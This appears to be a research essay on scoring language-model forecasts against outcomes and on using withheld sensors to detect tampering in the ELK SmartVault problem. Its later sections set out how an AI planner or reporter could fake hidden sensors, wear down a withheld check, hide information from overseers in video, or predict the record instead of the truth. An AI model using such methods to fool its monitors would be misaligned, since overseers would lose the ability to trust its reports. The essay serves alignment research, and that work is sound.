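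Resolved forecasts are a noisy training signal. If the right probability was 0.3 and the event happened anyway, training reinforces the wrong answer. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main obstacles, along with the fact that models can easily get a reward without sound reasoning. A model that reasons badly still gets a yes-or-no question right about half the time. Only a large number of questions can average out this noise.

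In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated automatically from news. The training forecasts had cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025, and the test forecasts had cutoffs from February 2025 onward. A second language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, resolved the questions using later news, and the researchers discarded any it couldn't resolve with high confidence. Gemini had no access to the forecasts and was not updated during training.

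For *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the team followed the same procedure with a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 7,076 training questions. A fixed resolver outside the training loop again took the outcomes from later news. These are the Brier scores from both studies:

| Model and test questions | Before training | After training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 293 questions written by people on Metaculus | 0.2472 | 0.1793 | 27% |
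| Qwen3-32B, 500 generated questions | 0.2432 | 0.1979 | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 965 generated questions (trained on the Brier score) | 0.1861 | 0.1648 | 11% |

The 27% improvement is large, but the untrained Qwen model was barely better than always answering 0.5, which scores 0.25. After training, it also beat Qwen3-235B, a model seven times its size, which scored 0.2111 on the Metaculus questions. On those questions, training reduced the smaller model's calibration error (the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened) from 0.22 to 0.10.

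For GPT-OSS-120B, the better baseline is the share of test-set events that happened, 28.5%. Always answering 0.285 would score about 0.204. The model improved on that by 9% before training and by 19% after. Most of the gain from training seems to have come from better calibration. AUROC, which measures only ranking, rose modestly from 0.725 to 0.751, while the calibration error fell by about half.

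The choice of scoring rule made less difference than training did. Four of the five proper scoring rules the team tried gave final Brier scores between 0.1648 and 0.1680, and the fifth, which puts most of its weight on probabilities near 0.5, gave 0.1731. The team ran each rule once, then repeated the logarithmic and Brier versions with three random seeds and found that small differences in overall performance depended on the seed.

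The results call for caution, partly because most of the researchers on these two papers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the software used to generate the questions. Qwen3 may also have already seen some of the outcomes. *Future-as-Label* states that every training event resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, but Alibaba has published no official cutoff and released the weights only in April 2025, after all the training cutoffs and some of the test cutoffs. The untrained model's poor scores suggest that it remembered few of the outcomes, so a leak probably doesn't explain the result, though it could have contributed.

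In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) noted the missing cutoff and tested only on events from May 2025 onward. They also dropped the yes-or-no format for most questions, which makes a lucky guess much less likely. A typical question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025, and the model gives a name and a probability that the name is correct.

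One language model read about 248,000 news articles and wrote up to three questions from each, with the answer copied from the article. Another discarded questions that were ambiguous or about the past, and chose the best one per article. Over 40% of the chosen questions contained their own answer, despite explicit instructions against this. The second model rewrote or rejected most of these, and a text search removed the rest. About 52,000 of the initial 745,000 questions remained.

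Leaked answers make outcomes a poor target for training as well as for testing. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions, its forecasts got worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. The same amount of training with the leaks removed improved its forecasts.

This study used news articles as the record of outcomes. A language model only judged whether the forecaster's answer meant the same thing as the article's, for example when one included a middle name and the other didn't. In manual checks, these judgments were correct at least 95% of the time. In another check, a model given the source articles produced the expected answer to 95% of the training questions.

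Chandak and colleagues also found that the Brier score, used as a reward, gives models little incentive to guess on hard questions. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is correct and q the probability it states. Their version of the score has an expected value of 2pq − q², which is highest at q = p, where it equals p². If the best guess has a 10% chance of being correct, giving it with q = 0.1 has an expected reward only 0.01 higher than not answering. Models trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for a correct answer raises the expected reward to p + p², or 0.11 in this example, and leaves the best q unchanged. With this change, the share of "Unknown" answers dropped to about 4%, and accuracy improved.

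The resulting 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B on 302 test questions from news outlets absent from the training data. It was also more accurate than Qwen3-235B, but less accurate than some other large models.

Resolved events are a strong training signal. But all three studies trained the models' answers, not a probe. Their training used no consistency objective and was not designed to elicit what the model already represented as true. A forecast that improves after thousands of rounds of training may reflect a newly learned skill, or even human belief. The comparisons were mostly with other models, and a model that starts near 0.25 can improve a lot just by moving closer to what a well-informed crowd would say.

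The datasets could still be useful for probes. A linear probe with 4,096 weights would have more than twelve outcomes per weight from 52,000 questions. The number of independent outcomes would be lower, because many of the articles cover the same wars, elections and markets.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

If consistent forecasts were reliably accurate, nobody would need to wait for outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether they are, using ten rules of probability, including the negation and paraphrase rules that label-free methods use.

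They measured inconsistency as the profit available to a trader. Imagine that the forecaster offers to trade at its stated probabilities. If these are inconsistent, a trader can bet against them so as to make money whatever happens, which is called arbitrage. The arbitrage measure V is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For a claim with probability a and its negation with probability b, it is

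V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Take a forecaster that gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The trader's best move is to shift the two prices to 0.4495 and 0.5505, which sum to 1. For each statement, the trader then receives the logarithm of the new probability of what happened divided by the old one. The forecaster gave the negation a 0.4 probability of being false, so if the claim is true, the profit is log(0.4495/0.5) + log(0.4495/0.4) = −0.106 + 0.117, or about 0.01. If the claim is false, the profit is also about 0.01. When the probabilities are 0.89 and 0.01, the sum also misses 1 by 0.1, but the profit is 0.057, because an error of the same size changes the logarithms more near certainty.

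Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check. By that standard, o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting sites. After the events had resolved, they calculated how strongly forecasters' average V correlated with their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

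| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions generated from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rule did well on both sets of questions. Negation and paraphrase were much less dependable, and on the news questions, the forecasters that broke the negation rule more also tended to be slightly more accurate. This counts against CCS, whose consistency loss is a negation check.

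General ability accounts for some of the correlation, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The error rate on MMLU, a broad exam-style test that has nothing to do with the future, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for all ten rules together. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested a limited range of forecasters. The correlations also can't separate T from H, because a good crowd forecast would be both consistent and accurate.

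A more direct test is to make a forecaster more consistent and see whether its accuracy improves. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini a question along with logically related ones, finds the trader's best prices, and answers with the corrected price. Repeating the correction on its own output made the system steadily more consistent on the rule used for the correction, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other rules.

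This is compatible with the theorem of Predd and colleagues that, for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every possible case. The guaranteed gain can be tiny. Moving the probabilities of a claim and its negation from 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.45 and 0.55 improves the total Brier score by 0.005, or 0.0025 per statement, whether the claim is true or false. The guarantee also covers only the two statements together. If the claim is true, lowering its probability from 0.5 to 0.45 worsens the score on the claim itself from 0.25 to about 0.30.

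Training on outcomes, by contrast, made forecasts more consistent. Chandak and colleagues ran the same kind of checks on their model, using questions about events up to 2028. Training improved the arbitrage measure by 44%, although the reward did not include consistency. These are single experiments on small models, but they fit the symmetry argument. A forecaster can become consistent without learning anything about the world, but learning to predict accurately tends to remove contradictions too.

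### How AI forecasts now compare with human ones

Outcomes can separate T from H only on questions where the two differ, so it matters how much better AI systems forecast than people do. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Models had already overtaken the general public, but superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting events) did better than GPT-4.5, with a score of 0.081.

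The gap has closed since then. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live benchmark that takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and generates the other half from data series such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on market questions, which no system had done before. On September 5, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Metaculus had projected in February that AI would not pass its professional forecasters until mid-2027.

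The strength of the evidence for parity is disputed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions once, in 2024, while the AI systems they are compared with keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute that runs ForecastBench acknowledges the same limitation and plans a new round with superforecasters this fall. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter article by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes the tournament results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, found professionals still ahead of individual bots on the FutureEval leaderboard. The best AI systems now seem about as good as the best human forecasters, and there is little evidence that they are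 much better.

The market price is the most informative comparison for separating T from H, because it combines what many people believe. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) used ForecastBench's public data to test 527 sets of forecasts against the market price shown in the question. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat it on an uncorrected test, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 lower than the market's. After a correction for running 527 tests, no entry demonstrably beat the price. Dominus calculates that chance alone would produce about two apparent winners.

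This casts some doubt on how much of an AI's forecast is its own. ForecastBench's baseline models score 51.5 on market questions without seeing the market price and 68.1 when they see it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Repeating the price would score 70.9. The models therefore got nearly all of their apparent skill from the price, which reflects what people believe, and their changes to it made their forecasts slightly worse. The best systems do better, but outsiders don't know what their prompts contain. An experiment on T and H should therefore withhold market prices from the model, and ideally the articles that quote them.

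The top systems are also a poor guide to what a single model represents as true. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning, so there is no single set of activations for a probe to read. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems, so a single model might soon forecast as well, but current results don't establish that.

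Meanwhile, human belief is moving toward the AI forecasts. Telling the Future reports that top forecasters already use AI for research, and AI companies trade on prediction markets. FutureSearch bets real money wherever its system disagrees with the price, and was up 6% between June and September. Such trades push the price toward the AI's estimate. A market price in late 2026 is therefore partly an AI forecast, and researchers who want a purely human forecast may have to ask people directly and keep AI tools away from them.

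Detecting small differences takes many resolved questions. The superforecasters' margin of 0.017 over the market comes from 57 resolved questions, and its 95% interval only just excludes zero. With the same scatter, detecting a margin of 0.005 would take roughly 680 questions.

Researchers can reduce that number by choosing questions whose market price is not close to 0 or 1. About half the market questions on ForecastBench have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, which leaves little room for disagreement. If the market price is 0.97 and a model correctly gives 0.99, telling them apart with a 2% risk of error takes about 400 independent questions of this kind. If the price is 0.5 and the model correctly gives 0.7, 84 are enough. Dominus found that the average forecaster also does best relative to the market when the price is near 0.5.

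Questions built from data series may be better still. Seventeen AI submissions rank above the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which uses only questions of this kind. Forecasting them well takes looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar things have happened, and AI systems can do far more of this than a person has time for. T and H should differ more on these questions, though mostly because people haven't done the work, and rarely because they are confident of something false.

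Evidence on other kinds of questions is thinner. Astral Codex Ten reports that conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if some condition were met, were markedly worse than ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago, and that a new test is under way. Long-range forecasts are also hard to judge. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, and that most of those had the shortest deadlines.

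## What do sensor readings withheld from the overseers add?

Withheld sensor readings can supply outcomes about the SmartVault itself, which the thousands of outcomes in news archives and prediction markets don't cover. The vault's owner wants to know whether a particular plan leaves the diamond on its pedestal. If the owner puts a scale under the pedestal and hides its readings from the people who judge the camera footage, each reading is an outcome they don't know, and it arrives in seconds instead of months.

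There are at least three ways to use a hidden scale. People often run them together, because in each of them somebody or something goes without the reading. It matters a great deal who that is. (The planner in the table is the search procedure that picks the vault's actions.)

| Design | Who or what goes without the reading | Use of the reading | What the design handicaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome scoring | The human evaluators | A program scores the reporter's answers against it | A human simulator that relies on the footage |
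| Hold-out labelling | The predictor, which nobody asks to forecast it | A person looks at it before labelling the reporter's training examples | A human simulator that relies on the footage |
| Cross-checking | The planner, whose score ignores it | The owner compares the forecast reading with the forecast footage | Plans that fake only the footage |

### Outcome scoring

In outcome scoring, the reporter gives a probability that the diamond will be on the pedestal when the plan ends. A program then checks whether the scale records the right weight and computes a Brier score. The rationale, from Christiano and colleagues, is that if a training set contained situations that people can't judge from the footage, and the developers knew what happened some other way, the labels would favour the direct translator over the human simulator.

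A plan might swap the diamond for a glass replica that looks perfect on camera but is too light. The human simulator gives a probability of 0.99 that the diamond is there, for a Brier score of 0.98. The direct translator gives 0.01 and scores 0.0001. The two give the same answer on plans where the camera shows what really happened, so the comparison depends on how many swaps the data contain. If one episode in a hundred is a swap, the owner needs 299 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

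Any swap the owner stages is a trick that people can think of. Christiano and colleagues found a weakness in a similar proposal, in which one person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who watches, and then supplies the labels. Suppose people could discover 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. The observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets this case wrong. But a reporter that looks for all 100 flaws, as an extremely thorough person might, gets every label right without being a direct translator. It fails later, when a strong AI system corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows.

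A scale has an advantage over a human operator because it records the missing weight even if nobody understands how the diamond left. But to benefit from this, the owner has to train on episodes in which a strong system did something people don't understand. Someone has to let those episodes happen, and it seems sensible to run them with a cheap stone.

### Hold-out labelling

Christiano's Alignment Research Center post *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses hold-out labelling under the name "hold out sensors". (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge.) The owner adds a second set of instruments, such as cameras, microphones or seismographs. The predictor still forecasts only the original camera's footage. The person who labels the reporter's training examples first checks the extra readings, which sometimes reveal tampering that the footage doesn't show.

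A person who sees the actions a and the visible footage v would conclude H(a, v). When the labeller also sees the new sensor's withheld reading w, the labels become H(a, v, w). A human simulator that computes H(a, v) then makes a mistake whenever w changes the labeller's mind, while the direct translator doesn't.

Christiano's worry is that training would find a better simulator instead:

H′(a, v) = H(a, v, ŵ), where ŵ is a forecast of w

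H′ forecasts the hidden reading, adds the forecast to the evidence, and answers with what a person who had all of that evidence would conclude. If the forecasts are good, H′ fits the labels as well as the direct translator does. Christiano thinks that H′ need not take much more computation than the original simulator, and that the AI might need little computation to deduce that the sensors exist, either by noticing them or from what it learns about the owner's past actions. Even if the AI is unsure whether a sensor exists, it can forecast what the sensor would record and include that.

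H′ is still a better reporter than H, since it is wrong only about plans that fool both the camera and the scale. But the planner searches for plans that the reporter approves. H′ approves a plan in which the diamond is stolen only if the predicted scale reading also looks right, so the search now favours plans that fool both instruments. The scale was informative because nothing in the system selected for plans that fool it, and the reporter's training has removed that protection.

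The owner might respond by collecting all the AI's training data before installing the scale and deleting every record of buying it. This is plausible, since developers control what data their models get. It would hide this particular scale, but the AI could still learn that people own scales and that a person who distrusts a camera tends to add other instruments. Deleting everything a capable model could use to infer this would probably damage the model in other ways. So hold-out labelling seems to work only against systems that are bad at guessing what their overseers might do.

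### Cross-checking

Wentworth (2022), in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, drops the reporter. He calls the use of held-out data to train an honest reporter "pretty hopeless" and asks only whether the predictor expects a plan to tamper with the sensors. He holds the readings out "from the planner during planning, not from the predictor during training", so the predictor learns to forecast the scale's readings as well as the camera's, and nobody has to keep the scale secret.

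With the same letters as before, the predictor encodes a joint distribution over both readings for any plan:

P(v, w | do(a))

The term do(a) means that the system carries out plan a. The planner picks the plan with the highest expected score, given the footage so far:

a* = argmaxₐ E[u(v) | do(a), earlier footage]

The score u depends on v and not on w, and the argument follows from that. Let a₁ be a plan that fakes only the footage, and a₂ a plan that fakes the footage in exactly the same way and also fakes the scale. Both give the same distribution of v, so

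E[u(v) | do(a₁)] = E[u(v) | do(a₂)]

and the planner is indifferent between them. Now suppose that faking the scale uses up time or equipment that could have made the false footage more reliable. If this lowers the expected score by any amount c > 0, then a₂ scores c less than a₁, and the planner will not choose it. The owner compares the forecast footage with the forecast weight, sees that they don't match, and rejects the plan before anything has happened to the diamond.

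Some made-up numbers show how this works when the score is 1 if the footage shows a diamond and 0 otherwise.

| Plan | Expected score | Forecast weight |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond | 0.97 | Correct |
| Remove the diamond and feed old footage to the camera | 0.99 | Zero |
| Do the same and also rig the scale | 0.98 | Correct |

The planner picks the second plan, and the scale's reading exposes it. Unlike hold-out labelling, this doesn't rely on the AI's ignorance, because the planner gains nothing by rigging the scale even if the predictor models it perfectly.

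Wentworth thinks this is probably enough to detect tampering by the planner itself. That seems right if the planner just searches over plans using this score. It's less clear if the planner is a trained network, because training may have given it habits or goals that aren't in u. And when c is exactly zero, the two plans get the same score, so the planner could still rig the scale.

### One fake for every sensor

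Wentworth's argument also assumes that faking the scale takes an additional step, but a commenter on his post described a case where faking the withheld reading doesn't. Two identical cameras hang from the ceiling, and the planner's score uses only one of them. If nobody tampers, their pictures should agree to within about a pixel. The planner puts up a screen some distance from both cameras to fool the one used in the score, and the screen happens to fool the withheld one too. The pictures still agree, although the score didn't reward fooling the second camera.

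Another commenter added that this gets worse with more visible sensors. Suppose that faking one camera's feed takes one unit of effort and making a counterfeit diamond takes five. With one visible camera, the easiest trick is to fake its feed, and a withheld camera would expose it. With ten visible cameras, faking every feed takes ten units, so the planner makes the counterfeit instead. The withheld cameras then show a diamond too, so they no longer expose the trick.

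The commenter proposes withholding whole kinds of measurement, chosen so that faking the visible ones doesn't help with faking the withheld ones. A scale is better than an eleventh camera because a replica that looks right may still weigh the wrong amount. The owner also has to know how the two readings should be related when nobody has tampered, which is easy for a camera and a scale but may be hard for a power grid or a company's accounts.

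### A thief who wants to fool everyone

A human thief has a reason to fool the owner, so would want to fake every sensor, including those the planner ignores. Wentworth divides this problem into cases according to what the thief has.

If the thief knows little about the diamond, earlier readings can serve as the withheld data. For example, if the stone has a tiny flaw that the thief has never noticed, a screen showing a fake diamond will lack the flaw, and the predictor's forecasts will show the change. This fails if the screen was already up at the first reading, because the owner then has no reading of the real stone to compare with.

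If the thief can run the vault's AI, no method gives a full guarantee, because the thief can ask the reporter whether it expects a theft and then do the opposite. Wentworth assumes that thieves don't have this access.

The remaining case is a thief who has the real diamond and uses it to generate the false readings. The forecast readings can then be identical whether or not the theft happens, so cross-checking finds nothing. Wentworth has no solution, but he expects one to exist because the actions still contain information about the theft. He also points out that the predictor may not work out whether the diamond is gone, because it can forecast the readings without doing so.

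*Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Wentworth and two others, develops that last point. It considers a plan that feeds every sensor exactly what it would have recorded if the system had done nothing. An efficient predictor could then stop tracking the real diamond and reuse its model of the diamond for the simulated one. A perfect direct translator would then answer "yes" to "Is the diamond in the vault?" wherever the real diamond was. The predictor has to represent the switch, so the owner could ask whether the sensors have been tampered with. But if the plan builds a second AI that is smarter than the predictor, the predictor may predict only that the footage will look good, not how. The owner would also have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors.

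A commenter objected that a system can't exploit what it doesn't know. Another person replied that the planner chooses the plan and may contain information that the predictor lacks. The two eventually agreed that the difficulty arises when the reporter has no access to the planner, which suggests giving the reporter that access.

### How a withheld check wears out

Suppose the owner catches the plan that faked the footage, rejects it, and takes the next best one. In the table above, the next best plan fakes the footage and also rigs the scale. It scores 0.98 and passes the cross-check, while guarding the diamond scores only 0.97. After a single rejection, the scale reading affects which plan is chosen, so the argument that the planner gains nothing by rigging the scale no longer holds.

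A commenter on Wentworth's post therefore called cross-checking "a recipe for knowing that you've failed to solve ELK" and said it works only once. Wentworth agreed. Another commenter thought "once" was too strict, especially if the developers respond to a failure by trying a completely different approach instead of patching the one that failed.

MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) supports the second commenter with arithmetic. Suppose 10% of the AI systems that developers might train are aligned, meaning that they pursue the intended goals, and a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developers discard every system that fails and train a new one from another idea, then out of 1,000 systems, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned ones pass, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead make the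 test part of the training loss, and misaligned systems can easily learn to pass, the chance stays at about 10%. Discarding failures helps less when the test is bad. If 1% of systems are aligned and these are only twice as likely to pass, it raises the chance to just 2%. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some such signals are still better used in training than held back for testing.

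MacDermott's calculation treats each new idea as an independent draw. A commenter pointed out that in reality the ideas probably succeed or fail together, and this is where the wear comes from even if nobody trains on the test. Each failure is evidence that tampering comes easily to systems of this sort, which makes it likelier that the next one to pass has merely tampered better. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities:

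- Tampering is uncommon. Half of all systems are honest, 45% fake only the camera, and 5% fake both instruments.
- Tampering is common. Only 5% are honest, 80% fake only the camera, and 15% fake both.

The table gives the probability that the first system to pass is honest.

| Failures before the first pass | Probability that the passing system is honest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 3 | 47% |
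| 5 | 34% |

The probability falls gradually towards 25%. The check is still useful after one failure, but after five, a pass is more likely than not to be a successful fake. These figures also assume that the developers don't use what they learn from a failure to get past the check. If they do, the probability should fall faster. The first commenter worried about this and wanted any team that triggers the safeguard to start over.

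Statisticians have studied the same problem in ordinary machine learning, where developers test successive models on one holdout set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that entrants in Kaggle competitions see their scores on a reused test set, and that a final, unused set often shows they have overfitted to it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that a holdout set stays reliable for much longer if each test reveals very little. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the holdout set. If the two are close, developers learn only that; otherwise they get the holdout result with random noise added. A holdout set of n examples can then answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with n, provided that the number of queries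 where the two results aren't close grows no faster than n².

Another of their results helps explain why failures use up the set. Suppose that for any design fixed in advance, the holdout data mislead the developers with probability β. If the developers have already received k bits of feedback, there are 2ᵏ possible histories, each of which could have led to a different design, so the risk is at most 2ᵏβ. With β = 0.001 and ten pass-or-fail results, this bound is more than 1 and guarantees nothing. But if at most one of the ten tests failed, only 11 histories are possible (no failure, or one failure in any of ten places), and the risk is at most 1.1%. An owner who wants a hidden scale to last should therefore reveal only whether a design passed, and use the scale on designs they already have good reason to trust.

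These guarantees cover developers who gradually fit their design to a particular set of readings, a problem that fresh readings from the same scale would fix. They don't cover a plan that rigs the scale, because it would falsify the fresh readings too. The owner needs a different kind of instrument to guard against such a plan. One commenter suggested several layers of withheld data, with each layer opened only after a design has passed the earlier ones and seems honest. For example, the owner might keep an X-ray machine in reserve as the layer after the scale.

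*Checksum Sensor Alignment* (lsusr, 2022) proposes provoking failures by telling an AI to find the simplest actions that make nine of ten sensors agree and one disagree. If the camera is the one that disagrees, the AI has probably hacked the camera rather than the other nine. People study the hack, fix the vulnerability and repeat until the AI can no longer make a single sensor disagree. Using each failure to improve the sensors is better than using it to select a system that passes. But the process also stops when the only remaining tricks fool all ten sensors together, such as a very good counterfeit. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that repeatedly improving the measurements can produce AI systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

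### Sensors nobody installed

Any real sensor can be found and rigged, so Christiano considers predicting the readings of sensors that don't exist, which the planner can't rig. The owner installs real sensors of random types in random places and trains a model, Predict+, to predict a sensor's reading from its description. For a new plan, the owner uses Predict+ to predict the readings of many hypothetical sensors and checks whether any would reveal tampering.

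This can fail because every description in the training data belonged to a real sensor. A model that can tell which sensors exist may have learned to predict what the dataset will contain given that somebody typed this description into it. If the model can tell that there is no such sensor, the description is only evidence that something odd is going on, and the forecast could be almost anything. The owner could instead ask what pattern of light would pass through a certain point in the room, without mentioning a sensor. But some process has to produce the training answers to such questions, and the model may just learn to predict what that process produces.

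It can also fail when Predict+ works as intended. Suppose the AI's policy is to search for sensors and rig every one it finds. If the hypothetical sensor had existed, the AI would have found and rigged it, so the correct forecast is that the sensor would give a false reading. In Christiano's most extreme case, the AI has secretly built many tiny machines that replace everything in the room with imitations. If somebody breaks an egg, the machines reproduce the sound of the shell cracking and assemble a yolk. No sensor that a person could interpret would show anything wrong.

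### Experiments after the fact

The owner might instead wait until the plan has finished and then investigate. A second AI could design an experiment to show that the owner has misunderstood the situation, for example by explaining how to build an X-ray machine that would show that the room is empty.

An experiment needs working instruments to record the result and working equipment to carry it out, and the first AI may have corrupted either. Christiano considers the reply that the owner could use the AI's own sensors and motors, since sabotaging them would cripple the AI. He gives three reasons the AI might tamper with them anyway. It may have built other tools or copies of itself and no longer need the originals. It may have kept the sensors usable for itself while making their output look innocent to people, for instance by hiding information in the fine detail of a dull video. Or the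 tampering may be worth more to it than the abilities it loses.

The second AI's experiment could also do the tampering. If it can stage convincing signs of a theft in any vault, those signs are no evidence of a theft. The owner could restrict the experiments to actions simple enough for people to understand, but that would put a human experimenter up against a very capable manipulator. The owner could instead measure how many steps it takes to produce suspicious evidence, on the assumption that exposing existing tampering is quicker than staging it from scratch. Christiano gives a case in which this fails. Suppose an AI can spend 10N + 100 steps on tampering that then takes N steps to undo. After 200 steps of tampering, the owner can expose it in 10, far fewer than the 100 or so needed to stage it in an untouched vault. After 2,100 steps, exposing it takes 200, so the vault with more thorough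 tampering looks safer than the untouched one.

The owner could also interrupt the plan halfway, when the tampering may still be visible. In Christiano's counterexample, an AI first installs a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Any change to the plan then stops the tampering, so no similar plan shows it. He adds a more realistic version, in which the surroundings are chaotic and a change at step 17 alters what the AI can do at step 140.

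### How likely these failures are

Christiano claims only that these failures are possible. He says that estimating their probability would be interesting but that he is "definitely not" doing so. He also says that the two hopes behind the proposals may hold in practice, namely that other sensors or experiments would expose tampering and that hidden tampering resembles visible tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* likewise asked entrants to handle a vault where no further action reveals that anything is wrong, but says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

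The group wants a method that would still be reliable for systems far more capable than people, so it rules out a proposal if there is one coherent story in which it fails, however strange the story is. The tiny machines are a good reason not to call a hidden scale a solution, but they don't justify leaving the scale out of a vault run by an AI that can't build them. For such an AI, the shared screen and the worn-out check seem much more pressing. Estimating the actual probabilities would require experiments on trained models, such as the benchmarks for measurement tampering that researchers have since built.

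The Alignment Research Center later took a more favourable view of simply having many good sensors. It considers it "kind of insane" to imagine a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving a trace. Other AI systems could help design the sensors and look for weaknesses. The sensors would only have to show whether a set of records might result from tampering, not establish what happened, and the owner could reject anything that looked even slightly odd.

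The group still had two worries. The first was that the world would be unstable if the most capable AI systems would tamper if they could and only strong defences stopped them. The second was about what a predictor learns to forecast when developers train it on sensor readings. If a reading is just whatever ends up in a file in a data centre, an AI that can rewrite the file can change the reading without touching the scale.

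## Does agreement with outcomes pick out the truth or only the predicted record?

Scoring answers against outcomes really means scoring them against records. The program that checks the vault's reporter reads a weight from a file, and a forecasting site uses the yes or no that its resolver entered. A record can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it, and a reporter can score well by predicting the record instead of the event. There are then at least four candidates that a search for consistent answers might find:

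- T(x), the model's own estimate of the probability that x is true
- H(x), the probability it expects people to give x now
- L(x), the probability it expects people to give x later, after the question has resolved
- R(x), its estimate of the probability that the resolver will record x as true

A reporter that answers with R is a record predictor. The table compares the four candidates on made-up cases, with each probability followed by its Brier score against the record.

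| Claim | Record | T | H | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drug trial will meet its main goal | No (correct) | 0.1 (0.01) | 0.8 (0.64) | 0.1 (0.01) | 0.1 (0.01) |
| A river will flood the town this spring | Yes (correct) | 0.9 (0.01) | 0.2 (0.64) | 0.9 (0.01) | 0.9 (0.01) |
| Employers will cut jobs in June | No (wrong) | 0.9 (0.81) | 0.2 (0.04) | 0.1 (0.01) | 0.1 (0.01) |
| A heatwave will kill more than 500 people | No (wrong) | 0.9 (0.81) | 0.3 (0.09) | 0.8 (0.64) | 0.1 (0.01) |

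Where the record is correct, outcomes penalise H but can't separate T, L and R. In the jobs example, people believe the first official estimate, which misses the job cuts. In the heatwave example, the official count includes only deaths that a doctor attributed to heat, and most people come to doubt it, so L differs from R. T scores worse than H, L and R in both examples.

The scoring rule is designed to reward predicting what the resolver records. If r is the probability that the resolver records yes, the expected excess loss from stating q is (q − r)². In the earlier examples, r equaled the probability of the event, so a correct T was the best answer. When the two differ, r is the best answer, and T has an expected excess loss of (T − r)². Consistency checks can't separate T from R, just as they couldn't separate T from H, because R satisfies the negation and paraphrase rules as long as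 the resolver applies them. R then has a lower expected loss than T whenever the model can foresee a mistake in the record.

Random mistakes hardly matter. If a clerk enters the wrong answer 3% of the time and T is 0.8, then R is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.782. Researchers would need about 8,400 independent questions to tell T and R apart, and which one they chose would make little difference.

Suppose that on 1% of questions the model expects the record to be wrong, with T at 0.95 and R at 0.05. As with the diamond swaps, 299 questions give a 95% chance of at least one such case. If the record turns out as R predicts, T's score on that question is worse by 0.90. This decides the comparison, because T and R agree on all other questions. Collecting more outcomes makes it more likely that R scores better than T.

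### A person who has seen the future footage

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describes a version of this problem in the SmartVault. Some entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help a person predict future video. This seems to favour the direct translator, since knowing what is really happening should help with prediction.

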